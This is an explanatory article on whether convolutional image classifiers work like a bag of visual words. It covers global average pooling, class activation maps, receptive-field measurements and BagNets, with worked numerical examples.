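# Do convolutional networks classify images as a bag of visual words?

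## Visual words, part detectors and the claim about convolutional networks

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "Lakeland terrier" or "living room". For much of the 2010s the most accurate classifiers were convolutional neural networks, which pass a picture through a stack of layers made of small learned filters. They replaced the bag of visual words, a method that counts the local patterns in a picture and ignores their positions. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) inferred that a convolutional network learns its own bag of words, in which the words are detectors for things like a dog's face or a sofa. If they were right, the parts present in a photograph would largely explain its label, and their arrangement would hardly matter.

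### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three to a pixel. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights. At every position in the grid the layer multiplies a filter's weights by the numbers in the patch at that position, adds up the products, adds a constant and, in most networks, replaces a negative result with zero. In the notation of *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), a survey of the field, the result for filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ is

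$$a_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^\top x_{i,j} + b_k,\; 0),$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the patch, $w_k$ the filter's weights and $b_k$ the constant. The number $a_{i,j,k}$ is an activation. Nobody writes the weights by hand: training adjusts them, over a large set of labelled pictures, until the network's final scores favour the right labels more often.

The layer applies each filter at every position, which produces a grid of activations called a feature map. A "unit" here means one channel of a layer, which is one filter applied at all positions. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, so its units respond to combinations of the patterns that the first layer detected. The receptive field of an activation is the region of the original image that can affect it, and it grows with depth. For example, two stacked layers of 3 × 3 filters, moved one step at a time, give a receptive field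 of 5 × 5 pixels.

Pooling layers shrink the feature maps, commonly by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. AlexNet, the 2012 network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton that started the field's turn to deep learning, uses five convolutional layers, with pooling, to reduce an image of 227 × 227 pixels to 256 feature maps of 6 × 6 positions.

What happens next matters a good deal for the bag-of-words question. AlexNet feeds those maps into fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every unit at every position, so a dog's face at the top left can count differently from one at the bottom right. Lin, Chen and Yan proposed a simpler ending in *Network In Network* (2013). Their global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average, a single number, and so "sums out the spatial information". They wanted fewer weights and less overfitting; a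 bag of words was not the aim. In the version Zhou and colleagues use, the score of class $c$ is then

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k,$$

with $F_k$ the pooled activation of unit $k$ and $w_k^c$ the weight that connects this unit to the class. Such a score is a logit. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits of all classes into probabilities that add up to one.

### The bag of visual words

The older method borrowed its name from text classification. As *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) explains, a program counts how often each word of a vocabulary occurs in a document and ignores word order. It skips very common words such as "and" and groups near-synonyms such as "gigantic" and "enormous". These counts are often enough to tell what the document is about.

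Images are not divided into words, so the visual version of the bag-of-words method has to create them. *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints* (Csurka, Dance and colleagues, 2004) set out the standard recipe in four steps.

1. A detector picks out distinctive points in the picture, and a descriptor summarises the patch around each. They used SIFT, which records the strength of edges in eight directions over a 4 × 4 grid and so turns a patch into 128 numbers.
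2. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the descriptors from the training pictures into groups of similar ones. Each group's centre becomes one visual word. They settled on 1,000 words.
3. For a new picture, the program assigns each patch to the nearest word and counts. The counts form a histogram, the "bag".
4. A classifier, trained on the histograms of labelled pictures, maps the new histogram to a class.

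A toy case with four words and two classes shows the arithmetic. The counts and weights are invented.

| Visual word | Count in a bicycle photograph | Count in a street photograph | Weight for "bicycle" | Weight for "building" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spokes | 5 | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| tyre edge | 3 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| leaves | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| window corner | 0 | 6 | −1 | +2 |

A linear classifier multiplies each count by its weight and adds the results. The bicycle photograph scores 5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 13 for "bicycle" and −5 for "building"; the street photograph scores −5 for "bicycle" and 12 for "building". Cutting the bicycle photograph into pieces and shuffling them leaves the counts at 5, 3, 2 and 0 and the bicycle score at 13, as long as no cut goes through a visual word. Another patch of spokes would add 2 to the bicycle score regardless of its position or surroundings.

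Only one of these two properties holds for every bag of visual words. Any classifier that receives only counts must give the shuffled picture the same score. A patch of spokes has a fixed value because the classifier is linear. Brendel and Bethge illustrate this with a picture of five unconnected wheels and nothing else, which in a linear bag provides more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle does. If a classifier counted wheels as evidence only when the histogram also contained a saddle, it would still ignore order, but a wheel would no longer have a fixed value.

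Csurka and colleagues tried both of the classifiers then usual in text work. One was naive Bayes, which treats the words in a picture as independent draws given the class. Its score is a product of probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is a weighted sum of the counts,

$$\log P(C) + \sum_t N_t \log P(v_t \mid C),$$

where $N_t$ is the number of times word $v_t$ occurs, so this classifier is linear too. The other was the support vector machine, which looks for the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest margin to the nearest training examples. On 1,776 pictures in seven classes, among them faces, cars, trees and phones, naive Bayes got 28% wrong and the support vector machine 15%. The linear form of the latter did best for every class but cars.

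The toy vocabulary is tidier than a real one. Csurka and colleagues warned that their visual words don't necessarily have a repeatable meaning such as "eyes" or "car wheels". A cluster of SIFT descriptors may only represent a certain kind of corner. They also expected that, as the number of classes grew, the method would no longer be able to tell them apart without geometric information.

In *Beyond Bags of Features* (2006), Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce argue that a bag of visual words cannot capture shape or separate an object from its background. Their spatial pyramid adds rough location by counting the visual words separately in the whole image, in each quarter and in each sixteenth. With a vocabulary of 200 words, this raised accuracy from 72.2% to 81.1% on fifteen kinds of scene, and from 41.2% to 64.6% on Caltech-101, a collection of 101 object categories. Doubling the vocabulary without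 adding location information raised scene accuracy only to 74.8%.

The size of the gain depended on the pictures, though. Most objects in Caltech-101 sit in the middle of the frame with little clutter, which makes position unusually informative. On a harder set of photographs, in which people and bicycles appear at all sizes and in all poses, the same pyramid added only three or four percentage points. A pyramid also records layout very coarsely, whereas parts-and-shape models, which Zhang et al. (2007) contrast with orderless methods, explicitly represent the spatial relations between an object's components.

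### Bigger words: the search for discriminative parts

A second line of work kept the bag-of-words representation and tried to improve the words. Singh, Gupta and Efros (2012), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches*, repeat an earlier complaint that most visual words encode bars and corners and would better be called "visual letters". They wanted units closer to real words, so they looked for patches that occur often and differ enough from the rest of the visual world for a detector to pick them out. A patch did not have to show something nameable, and some nameable things, such as walls, make useless detectors because most of them are plain.

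Their procedure alternates between grouping patches and detecting them. It starts from rough clusters of patches at least 80 pixels wide and trains a linear detector for each cluster against thousands of random photographs from the internet. It then runs the detectors on a second set of pictures not used in training, and the five strongest detections become the cluster's new members. The two sets then swap roles, and the clusters settle after four or five rounds. The procedure discards detectors that rarely fire on the new pictures. The remaining detectors include ones for arches and benches in the class "church", and for the centre table and seats in "meeting room".

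With vocabularies of 1,000 entries each, discriminative patches reached an average precision of 0.65 on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test set of object photographs, compared with 0.54 for ordinary visual words. Adding 250 pairs of patches that keep a constant position relative to each other raised this only to 0.66. Both vocabularies were already used with a spatial pyramid, which captures some of the layout, so the small gain may not mean that arrangement matters less when the words are large.

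Juneja, Vedaldi and colleagues (2013), in *Blocks that Shout*, gave the idea a name, the "bag of parts", and a sharper definition. A discriminative part should appear in many pictures of its own class and in few pictures from most other classes. It need not be exclusive. The door of a washing machine marks a laundromat, but kitchens and garages have them too. To score a candidate part, they take its $r$ strongest detections across all classes and compute the entropy of the class labels,

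$$H(Y \mid r) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid r)\,\log_2 p(y \mid r),$$

where $p(y \mid r)$ is the share of those detections that fall in pictures of class $y$. Entropy is low when a few classes account for nearly all of them, as with the washing-machine door, and high when they spread evenly, as with a bare wall. Using 50 such parts per class on 67 kinds of indoor scene, Juneja and colleagues reached 46.1% accuracy, against 38.1% for the patches of Singh and colleagues, who used 210 per class.

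In the same experiments, the Fisher vector, a refined encoding of ordinary low-level descriptors, scored 60.8% on those scenes without part detectors, and adding the parts raised the score only to 63.1%. Recognisable parts were therefore a good vocabulary in 2013 but not a necessary one, and it is unsafe to assume that a network trained purely for accuracy must learn them.

Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, used this history to frame a question about networks. They point out that low-level visual words form a distributed code, in which a single word gives little information about the class but a group of words together gives a lot. The search for mid-level patches, by contrast, is a search for single templates that can each indicate the class alone. They liken such templates to "grandmother cells", hypothetical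 neurons that respond only to one's grandmother. A grandmother cell for cats would need high recall, firing on all cats, and high precision, firing only on cats. Both kinds of vocabulary can go into a bag, and one has to examine a trained network to find out which kind it contains.

### What Zhou and colleagues claimed

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) had already found units that behaved as object detectors in a network trained to name scenes, with no information about objects. Their 2015 paper is mainly about class activation mapping, a way of showing which regions of a picture contribute to a class score, but it discusses the units again near the end.

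The network was AlexNet*-GAP, a version of AlexNet that replaces the fully connected layers with extra convolutional layers followed by global average pooling. Zhou and colleagues trained one copy on a form of ImageNet with 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 object classes, and another on Places, a collection of scene photographs. The ImageNet copy's top prediction is wrong on 44.9% of the validation pictures, slightly more than AlexNet's 42.6%. For a given class, the researchers ranked the units of the last convolutional layer by the weight $w_k^c$ and called the top ones the class-specific units. Then they collected the pictures that activated each of these units most strongly and cut out the region responsible.

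For the Lakeland terrier, the important units detected dog faces and body fur. For the living room, they detected sofas, tables and fireplaces, and for the classroom, they detected blackboards, chairs and tables. Zhou and colleagues say one could infer from this that the network "learns a bag of words, where each word is a discriminative class-specific unit". They add that several such units together influence which label the network gives each picture.

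A unit is "class-specific" here if it has a large weight for the class, so one unit can be specific to many classes. A dog-face detector, for example, presumably helps identify dozens of breeds but could not by itself tell a Lakeland terrier from an Airedale. On this view, each unit identifies a part, and the network needs several parts to identify a class. The claim therefore falls somewhere between a pure distributed code and a set of grandmother cells.

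The evidence behind the sentence is also thin. It consists of the three top units for each of three selected classes per dataset, shown through the pictures that excite them most. Zhou and colleagues did not shuffle any pictures to support it, or switch off any units, or report what share of a class score its top units supply. They presented it as an inference, in a single sentence. To test it one has to say what it commits them to, and it seems fair to read four statements into it:

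1. **Order invariance.** Rearranging the parts of a picture leaves the class scores unchanged.
2. **Additivity.** Each part adds the same evidence for a class, whatever else is in the picture.
3. **Units as part detectors.** Individual units respond when a given part is present and stay quiet otherwise.
4. **Reliance on a few class-specific units.** Most of the evidence for a class comes from a small number of units with large weights for it.

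The phrase "bag of words" implies order invariance and, if the bag is linear, additivity. The part detectors come from the rest of the sentence. The most generous reading is that the network relies on a few units for each class. Zhou and colleagues never say how many units a class needs, but without that reliance their examples would reveal little about how the network decides.

None of the four guarantees the others. For example, a linear classifier that uses separate visual-word counts for each quarter of the picture is additive but still sensitive to order. A network could also contain an excellent sofa detector but compute its living-room score from small contributions by three hundred other units.

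### What the competing views deny

Three other accounts of convolutional networks compete with this one, and they are not rivals to the same part of it.

According to the first, the features are spread over many units. Agrawal and colleagues, who studied AlexNet itself, concluded that it has a few grandmother-like units but that for most classes several features must fire together. This counts against reliance on a few units and, in its stronger forms, against part detectors too. It doesn't count against order invariance, because the classical bag of visual words was also a distributed code by their definition, and it ignored order completely.

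Another objection is that much of the evidence for a label lies outside the object it names. *No Spare Parts* (Mettes, van Gemert and Snoek, 2015) gives this some support. It started from a classifier that used GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, to describe each PASCAL photograph as a whole, with a mean average precision of 85.3%. Adding features from the labelled objects of the class in question raised this to 89.6%, features from objects of other classes raised it to 88.6%, and features from the background raised it to 86.1%. Sofa classification improved more with features from cats and dogs than with features from sofas, evidently because pets lie on sofas. The experiment shows that context contains useful information, but not whether a network trained in the ordinary way uses it. Even if it does, the network could still be using a bag of words, because a vocabulary can contain words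 for grass, fences and sleeping cats. Reliance on context contradicts only the additional idea that the words are parts of the labelled object, and it is hard to say what that idea would mean for a label such as "living room".

The view that arrangement matters contradicts order invariance, and usually additivity too, since a wheel would then count for more with a frame beside it. The extent of the conflict depends on how much of the image each visual word covers. Even a SIFT descriptor records the layout of edges within its patch, and a unit late in a network may have a receptive field wide enough to cover two eyes and a muzzle in their usual arrangement. A network made of such units could be quite sensitive to the arrangement of a dog's face and still give the same score whether the face was above or below the body.

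## What the arithmetic of the final layers implies

AlexNet*-GAP, the network that the bag-of-words sentence describes, computes each class score as a weighted sum of pooled activations, which no longer record where in the image each unit responded. Its last step is therefore a linear bag in the strict sense, with units in place of visual words. Zhou and colleagues used the weights in this sum to pick out their class-specific units.

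### Class activation mapping

Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the activation of unit $k$ at position $(x,y)$ of the last convolutional layer. Zhou and colleagues pool by adding up these activations, so that $F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$. Dividing by the number of positions, as a true average would, only rescales the weights. They also fix the classifier's constant term at zero. The logit of class $c$, which adds up weight times total activation, is then a double sum, over units and over positions. The order makes no difference, so one can go through the units first at each position:

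$$S_c = \sum_{x,y} \Big( \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y) \Big).$$

The sum in brackets is the class activation map,

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y),$$

which gives the amount that position $(x,y)$ adds to the logit, or subtracts from it if the value is negative. One could just as well apply the classifier at every position first and add up the results afterwards. Brendel and Bethge rely on the same interchange in their own models.

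Zhou and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the image and lay it over the photograph. For "barbell" the bright region covers the plates, and for "briard", a breed of dog, it covers the head. On a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" the flat lower part. They also drew boxes around the bright regions and scored them on ImageNet's localisation test, which requires a correct class among five guesses and a well-placed box. Their version of GoogLeNet, trained without boxes, failed on 37.1% of the test pictures, compared with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained with boxes. The positions in the map must therefore correspond at least roughly to places in the picture.

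For example, suppose the last layer has two units, one for dog faces and one for fur, and a 2 × 2 grid of positions. The weights for "Lakeland terrier" are 3 for the face unit and 1 for the fur unit.

| Position | Face activation | Fur activation | Local evidence (3 × face + 1 × fur) |
|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom left | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| bottom right | 0 | 3 | 3 |
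| total | 4 | 6 | 18 |

Summing over the units gives 3 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 18, and summing over the positions gives 13 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 18. Swapping the top left position with the bottom right one changes the map to 3, 0, 2 and 13, but the logit is still 18. Moving only the face activation to the top right, and leaving the fur where it was, changes the map to 1, 12, 2 and 3, which also adds up to 18. The logit therefore does not depend on whether the face is near the fur.

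Additivity also holds, at least for the logit, since the top left position adds 13 whatever the other three contain. The probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. Both properties come from the design of the last two layers. A network with random weights would have them too, so they cannot be evidence about what a network has learned.

### Rearranging activations and rearranging pixels

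The swap in the example happens inside the network, after the convolutional layers, whereas order invariance in image classification concerns rearranging the image itself. If someone cuts the photograph into quarters and shuffles them, the network recomputes all its activations. The face unit may have responded strongly partly because there was a neck below the muzzle. If its activation drops from 4 to 1, the logit drops from 18 to 9, even though the formula for $S_c$ still holds exactly.

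At the extreme, a unit could respond only to a complete dog with every part in its proper place. Its total activation would go into the same sum as everyone else's, and the network would be as sensitive to arrangement as one likes. Whether this is possible depends on how much of the picture can affect one activation. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of the receptive field for a network of $L$ layers in a single chain:

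$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filters in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the number of positions the filters of layer $i$ move at each step. A filter three positions wide adds two pixels to the field if the filters in all earlier layers move one position at a time, and four if those in one earlier layer move two. This is why the fields of deep networks grow quickly.

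This calculation gives a field 195 pixels wide in AlexNet and 212 in VGG-16, a deeper network from 2014. The field is 483 pixels wide in ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network from 2015 that became a standard, and 1,027 in the 101-layer version. Another common software library implements ResNet-50 slightly differently, which gives a field of 427 pixels. The usual input is 224 pixels wide, so a unit at the centre of ResNet-50's last feature map can, in principle, respond to the arrangement of the entire picture.

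The receptive fields also overlap heavily. Neighbouring positions in the last feature map of AlexNet lie 32 pixels apart in the image, so their 195-pixel fields share 163 pixels of width. A single cut through a photograph therefore disturbs many activations at once. A clean test of order invariance would scramble an image without changing its feature counts, but Brendel and Bethge note that the overlap makes this hard. They avoided this problem by building networks whose units can respond only to small patches. Another option is to shuffle the feature maps of an earlier layer, before later filters have combined neighbouring positions.

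### How much of the field matters

The receptive field is an outer limit, and most of the influence comes from its middle. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting paths. Take two layers of filters three pixels wide, in one dimension. The field is five pixels wide, but the middle pixel can reach the output by three routes, its neighbours by two each and the outermost pixels by one each. With more layers, the counts 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 turn into a bell curve. For $n$ layers of filters of width $k$ with equal weights, the standard deviation of that curve is

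$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}},$$

which grows with the square root of the depth, while the field itself grows in proportion to the depth. Going from 10 to 40 layers of 3-wide filters widens the field from 21 to 81 pixels but the standard deviation only from about 2.6 to 5.2.

Luo and colleagues call the region of pixels with a non-negligible influence on the output the effective receptive field. They measure it in a real network by computing how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. In a network for labelling street scenes, the full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the effective field was only about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 after. The growth suggests that information from a wider region than the initial random weights covered was of some use for the task.

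In a 2014 paper, Zhou and colleagues, the group that made the bag-of-words claim, measured how large a region of the image affects AlexNet's units. For each unit, they took the pictures that activated it most, made about 5,000 copies of each, and covered a different patch of 11 × 11 pixels in each copy. They recorded how much the activation changed and averaged the results over pictures. In the last pooling layer, the region that mattered averaged about 70 pixels wide, both for the network trained on objects and for the one trained on scenes. That is roughly a third of the input's width and a tenth of its area, enough for a dog's face but usually too little for a whole dog. The units of AlexNet*-GAP probably draw on a wider region, since it has extra convolutional layers at that point.

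The arithmetic is therefore more compatible with the bag-of-words reading of AlexNet than the 195-pixel field alone would suggest. ResNets are different. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) fitted a bell curve to each pixel's influence on the centre of ResNet-50's last feature map. Its standard deviation was about 65 pixels horizontally and 62 vertically. A rectangle extending one standard deviation from the centre in each direction covers about a third of a 224-pixel picture and, on such a curve, contains slightly less than half the influence. The curve was no wider for the deeper ResNet-152, at about 60 pixels, although that network's theoretical field is more than three times as wide as ResNet-50's.

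More recent designs use larger filters. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) introduced RepLKNet, with filters up to 31 positions wide, and compared it with ResNets on pictures enlarged to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. The measure was the smallest central area of the picture that holds a given share of the influence on the middle of the last feature map. *FFNet* (2024) reports the same measure for ConvNeXt-B, a modernised convolutional network with filters 7 positions wide.

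| Network | Area holding half the influence | Width of that area | Area holding 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 3.2% | 183 pixels | 22.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 3.9% | 202 pixels | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7.9% | 288 pixels | 64.6% |
| RepLKNet-31 | 43.2% | 673 pixels | 98.6% |

The percentages for the ResNets look small only because the images are so large. A square 183 pixels wide would cover two thirds of an ordinary 224-pixel input. In ConvNeXt-B and RepLKNet-31, the corresponding squares are wider than such an input. For these networks, the pooled sum at the end hardly limits sensitivity to arrangement. The measurements don't settle whether the units are in fact sensitive to it, since a unit can draw on a wide area and still respond mainly to the texture in it. The measurements also average over tiny changes to single pixels, so they may miss an effect that appears only when a whole leg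 is in the wrong place.

### Position after pooling

Information about layout can also survive global average pooling if different units respond to the same thing in different places. Pooling discards an activation's position within its feature map, but if one unit responds to faces in the upper half of the picture and another to faces in the lower half, their pooled values show which half contains a face.

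*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) showed that a network can learn to encode position in its channels. The researchers placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to name the cell. The network ended in global average pooling, with one channel for each cell and no later layers. It reached 100% accuracy on grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 cells. In a variant that shuffled the pooled values before a final linear layer, accuracy on the 7 × 7 grid fell to 21.4%.

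Islam and colleagues trained this network to report locations, so the experiment shows what is possible rather than what ordinary classifiers do. They also tested an ordinary classifier, ResNet-18, which kept its predicted class 87.4% of the time when they shifted ImageNet pictures at random by up to 16 pixels. In roughly one case in eight, the shift changed the label, even though every part of the picture stayed in the same place relative to the others.

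### Networks without the final sum

The formula for $S_c$ does not apply to the original AlexNet and VGG-16, because their fully connected layers weight each position separately. In the example, the face unit might have a weight of 3 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, because dogs' faces are usually near the top of a photograph. Moving the face down would then reduce its contribution from 12 to 4, even with the same activation. The score is also not additive, because the fully connected layers replace negative results with zero before passing them on.

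A classifier can work without position-specific weights in its final layers. Zhou and colleagues removed the fully connected layers from VGG and AlexNet and retrained the networks. VGG's error rose only from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose by 8.5 percentage points, but most of that increase disappeared once they added two convolutional layers before the pooling. Position may still matter, because the added layers can combine neighbouring activations and so may have recovered some of the arrangement before the pooling discarded it. The result also shows very little about the role of arrangement inside the receptive fields.

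### Ranking units by weight

With a pooled ending, each unit has exactly one weight for each class, so Zhou and colleagues could rank the units. They published three example units for each of six classes, or eighteen pairs of unit and class. AlexNet-GAP, the simpler version of the network, has 1,024 units in its last layer and therefore more than a million such pairs for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The eighteen examples show that some units with large weights look like part detectors, but we can't tell how typical they are without a count over all units.

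A unit with a large weight can also contribute little to the logit. Unit $k$ adds $w_k^c F_k$, so a unit with a weight of 3 adds nothing for an image in which it is inactive, while a unit with a weight of 1 and a total activation of 20 adds 20. The scale of the weights is also partly arbitrary. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and its constant by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves every score the network produces unchanged, but moves the unit down the ranking by weight.

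Later work took activation into account. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, ranked units by weight times activation for each picture. For a photograph that their classifier labelled "gardening", the leading units detected people, arms, plates and potted plants. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, multiplied a unit's weight for a class by its mean activation over the training pictures that the network assigned to that class. They applied this to a ResNet-50 trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to its input, and asked online workers about the top five units for each of 232 classes. The workers judged that the unit detected a separate object or the background in 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs, and the labelled object in the rest. Most, though not all, of the leading units in that network therefore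 seem to respond to the labelled object.

Even the contribution can mislead, because a label depends on differences between classes. Add the same constant to a unit's weights for all classes, and all the logits rise by the same amount. The softmax cancels this out, so the probabilities don't change, but the activation maps do, as *Beyond Softmax* (2025) points out. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, should keep such shared constants small, but it does not remove the underlying problem. The quantity that decides between classes $c$ and $d$ is

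$$S_c - S_d = \sum_k (w_k^c - w_k^d) F_k.$$

Suppose that in the earlier example "Airedale" has a weight of 3 for the face unit, the same as "Lakeland terrier", and 0.5 for the fur unit. Its logit is 12 + 3 = 15, compared with 18 for "Lakeland terrier". The face unit adds 12 points to both logits, so the three-point difference comes entirely from the fur unit. Ranking the units by weight would still put the face first for both breeds. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) therefore proposes maps that show the evidence for one class over a competing one.

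None of this rules out reliance on a few class-specific units. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) ran a test of this that Zhou and colleagues had not, on a ResNet-50 with 2,048 units before the classifier and 74.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy was 58.5% with only the ten largest weights for each class, and 55.2% with only the other 2,038. Ten units per class therefore carry much of the evidence, but the remaining units do nearly as well without them. These results fit neither a network that depends on a handful of detectors nor one that spreads its evidence evenly.

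Wong and colleagues then trained a new final layer on the same units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Using 20 to 30 units per class, this layer came within about two percentage points of the original accuracy. So a small number of units per class is enough for a classifier trained to rely on so few, although the ordinary final layer works differently.

They also tested whether people could learn anything from pictures of a few highly weighted units, the kind of evidence Zhou and colleagues had offered. Participants saw visualisations of five such units for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and had to choose which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the retrained layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

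## Networks built to see only small patches

Brendel and Bethge built networks called BagNets to get around the problem of overlapping receptive fields. BagNets cannot use spatial arrangement over any area larger than a small patch. Brendel and Bethge measured how well BagNets classify ImageNet photographs and compared them with ordinary networks.

### How a BagNet works

A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50. The blocks of ResNet-50 combine 1 × 1 filters with 3 × 3 filters. A 1 × 1 filter mixes only the units at one position, so it does not widen the receptive field. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters and changed a few of the step sizes. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which uses a BagNet to help diagnose a muscle disease, describes the largest version. In that version, a 1 × 1 layer and a 3 × 3 layer replace ResNet-50's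 opening layer of 7 × 7 filters, and only the first block in each of the four groups of blocks keeps its 3 × 3 filters.

That leaves five layers of 3 × 3 filters. The receptive field starts at one pixel, and these layers widen it by 2, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels in turn, because the step size doubles in each of the first three groups. The result is 33 pixels, which gives BagNet-33 its name. BagNet-17 lacks the last of these five layers, and BagNet-9 lacks the last two.

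The network then computes a label in three steps.

1. For each patch, the convolutional layers produce 2,048 activations, one for each unit of the last layer.
2. A linear classifier, the same one for every patch, turns these activations into 1,000 logits, one per class. The logits of one class over all patches form a heatmap.
3. The network averages each heatmap to get the logit of that class for the whole picture. The class with the highest logit becomes the label.

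Training uses only the labels of whole pictures; nobody labels the patches. If $g_c(p)$ is the evidence for class $c$ in patch $p$, and there are $N$ patches, the logit is

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{p} g_c(p).$$

AlexNet*-GAP computes a similar sum, but each of its terms can depend on most of the picture. In a BagNet, $g_c(p)$ depends only on the pixels of one small patch. Any rearrangement that preserves the set of patches therefore leaves the logit unchanged, and altering one patch changes only that patch's term. Order invariance and additivity thus hold by construction for the image itself, not just for the last feature map. Arrangement within a patch still matters, since a patch 33 pixels wide can contain an eye with its eyelid. Shuffling pieces of a photograph also creates new patches along the seams, which changes a BagNet's scores a little.

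BagNets have no explicit vocabulary. Csurka and colleagues assigned every patch to one of 1,000 visual words, whereas a BagNet describes each patch with 2,048 continuous numbers. Brendel and Bethge mention that these descriptions could be assigned to words, but they saw no gain in interpretability. A BagNet therefore tests order invariance and additivity but provides little evidence about part detectors, because its 2,048 units could just as well form a distributed code. In one experiment, Brendel and Bethge came close to the old method of counting by setting every value in BagNet-33's heatmaps to one if it exceeded a threshold and to zero otherwise. Each class score was then the number of patches that looked sufficiently like the class. At some thresholds, top-5 accuracy (the share of pictures whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses) stayed within three or four percentage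 points of the original.

### How far small patches go

BagNet-17 reached a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% on ImageNet, about the same as AlexNet, and BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. The best earlier bag-of-features systems had reached about 75%. The table's top-1 accuracies, which count only the best guess, come from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) for the BagNets and from *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) for the rest.

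| Network | Width of receptive field | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 41.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 55.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 61.3% |
| AlexNet | 195 pixels | 56.5% |
| VGG-16 | 212 pixels | 71.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 483 pixels | 76.1% |

The network that adds up patches 9 pixels wide picks the right class out of 1,000 for two pictures in five, although each patch covers less than 0.2% of a 224-pixel picture. BagNet-33 and ResNet-50 differ mainly in how widely they see, so the 15-point gap between them gives a rough estimate of how much a wider view improves accuracy. The estimate is rough because 1 × 1 filters also have fewer weights than 3 × 3 filters. Newer training methods have also raised ResNet-50's accuracy. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, tested a ResNet-50 with 80.3% top-1 and 95.1% top-5 accuracy, though a BagNet might also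 gain from the newer methods.

Later designs put a similar restriction on other kinds of network. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and, in every layer, lets each patch draw information from all the others. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, blocked most of this exchange, so that the class score became a sum of contributions from single patches. Their larger network reached 75.0% on ImageNet, compared with 83.6% for DeiT3-B, a standard transformer. Some exchange between neighbouring patches evidently helped accuracy a lot. The larger network still merged neighbouring patches between some layers, and without this its accuracy dropped to 71.5%. In another version, replacing simple averaging of neighbours with 3 × 3 filters raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%.

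The transformer of Jeanneret and colleagues sums over patches, but the sum is not additive in the sense used here. A softmax over all the patches determines each one's weight, so the same patch can contribute more in one picture than in another.

For faces, restricting a network to small patches seems to reduce accuracy little. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, built a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. It averages the features of separate patches, so one can trace the similarity of two faces back to pairs of patches. With 28-pixel-wide patches in 112-pixel-wide pictures, it was competitive with networks that process the whole face, and with 56-pixel patches it was more accurate. However, a 56-pixel patch covers a quarter of the picture, enough to include the eyes and nose in their usual arrangement.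 Ozturk and colleagues also tested a related design with a separate network for each region, but the whole-face network still did better than this design on the test sets with varied poses.

### The patches a BagNet relies on

Because every patch has its own logits, Brendel and Bethge could search the validation pictures for the patches with the most evidence for a class. They searched pictures of that class and pictures of other classes separately, which also shows why the network makes certain mistakes.

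Flamingo patches show beaks, which leads to confusion with storks and other birds. For "groom", the strongest patches show the transition from suit to neck. For "book jacket" they show text, so lettering on T-shirts and websites also counts as evidence for a book. Typewriter keys are mistaken for parts of a handheld computer. The tench is a large fish, but its best patches often show fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers pose with their catch.

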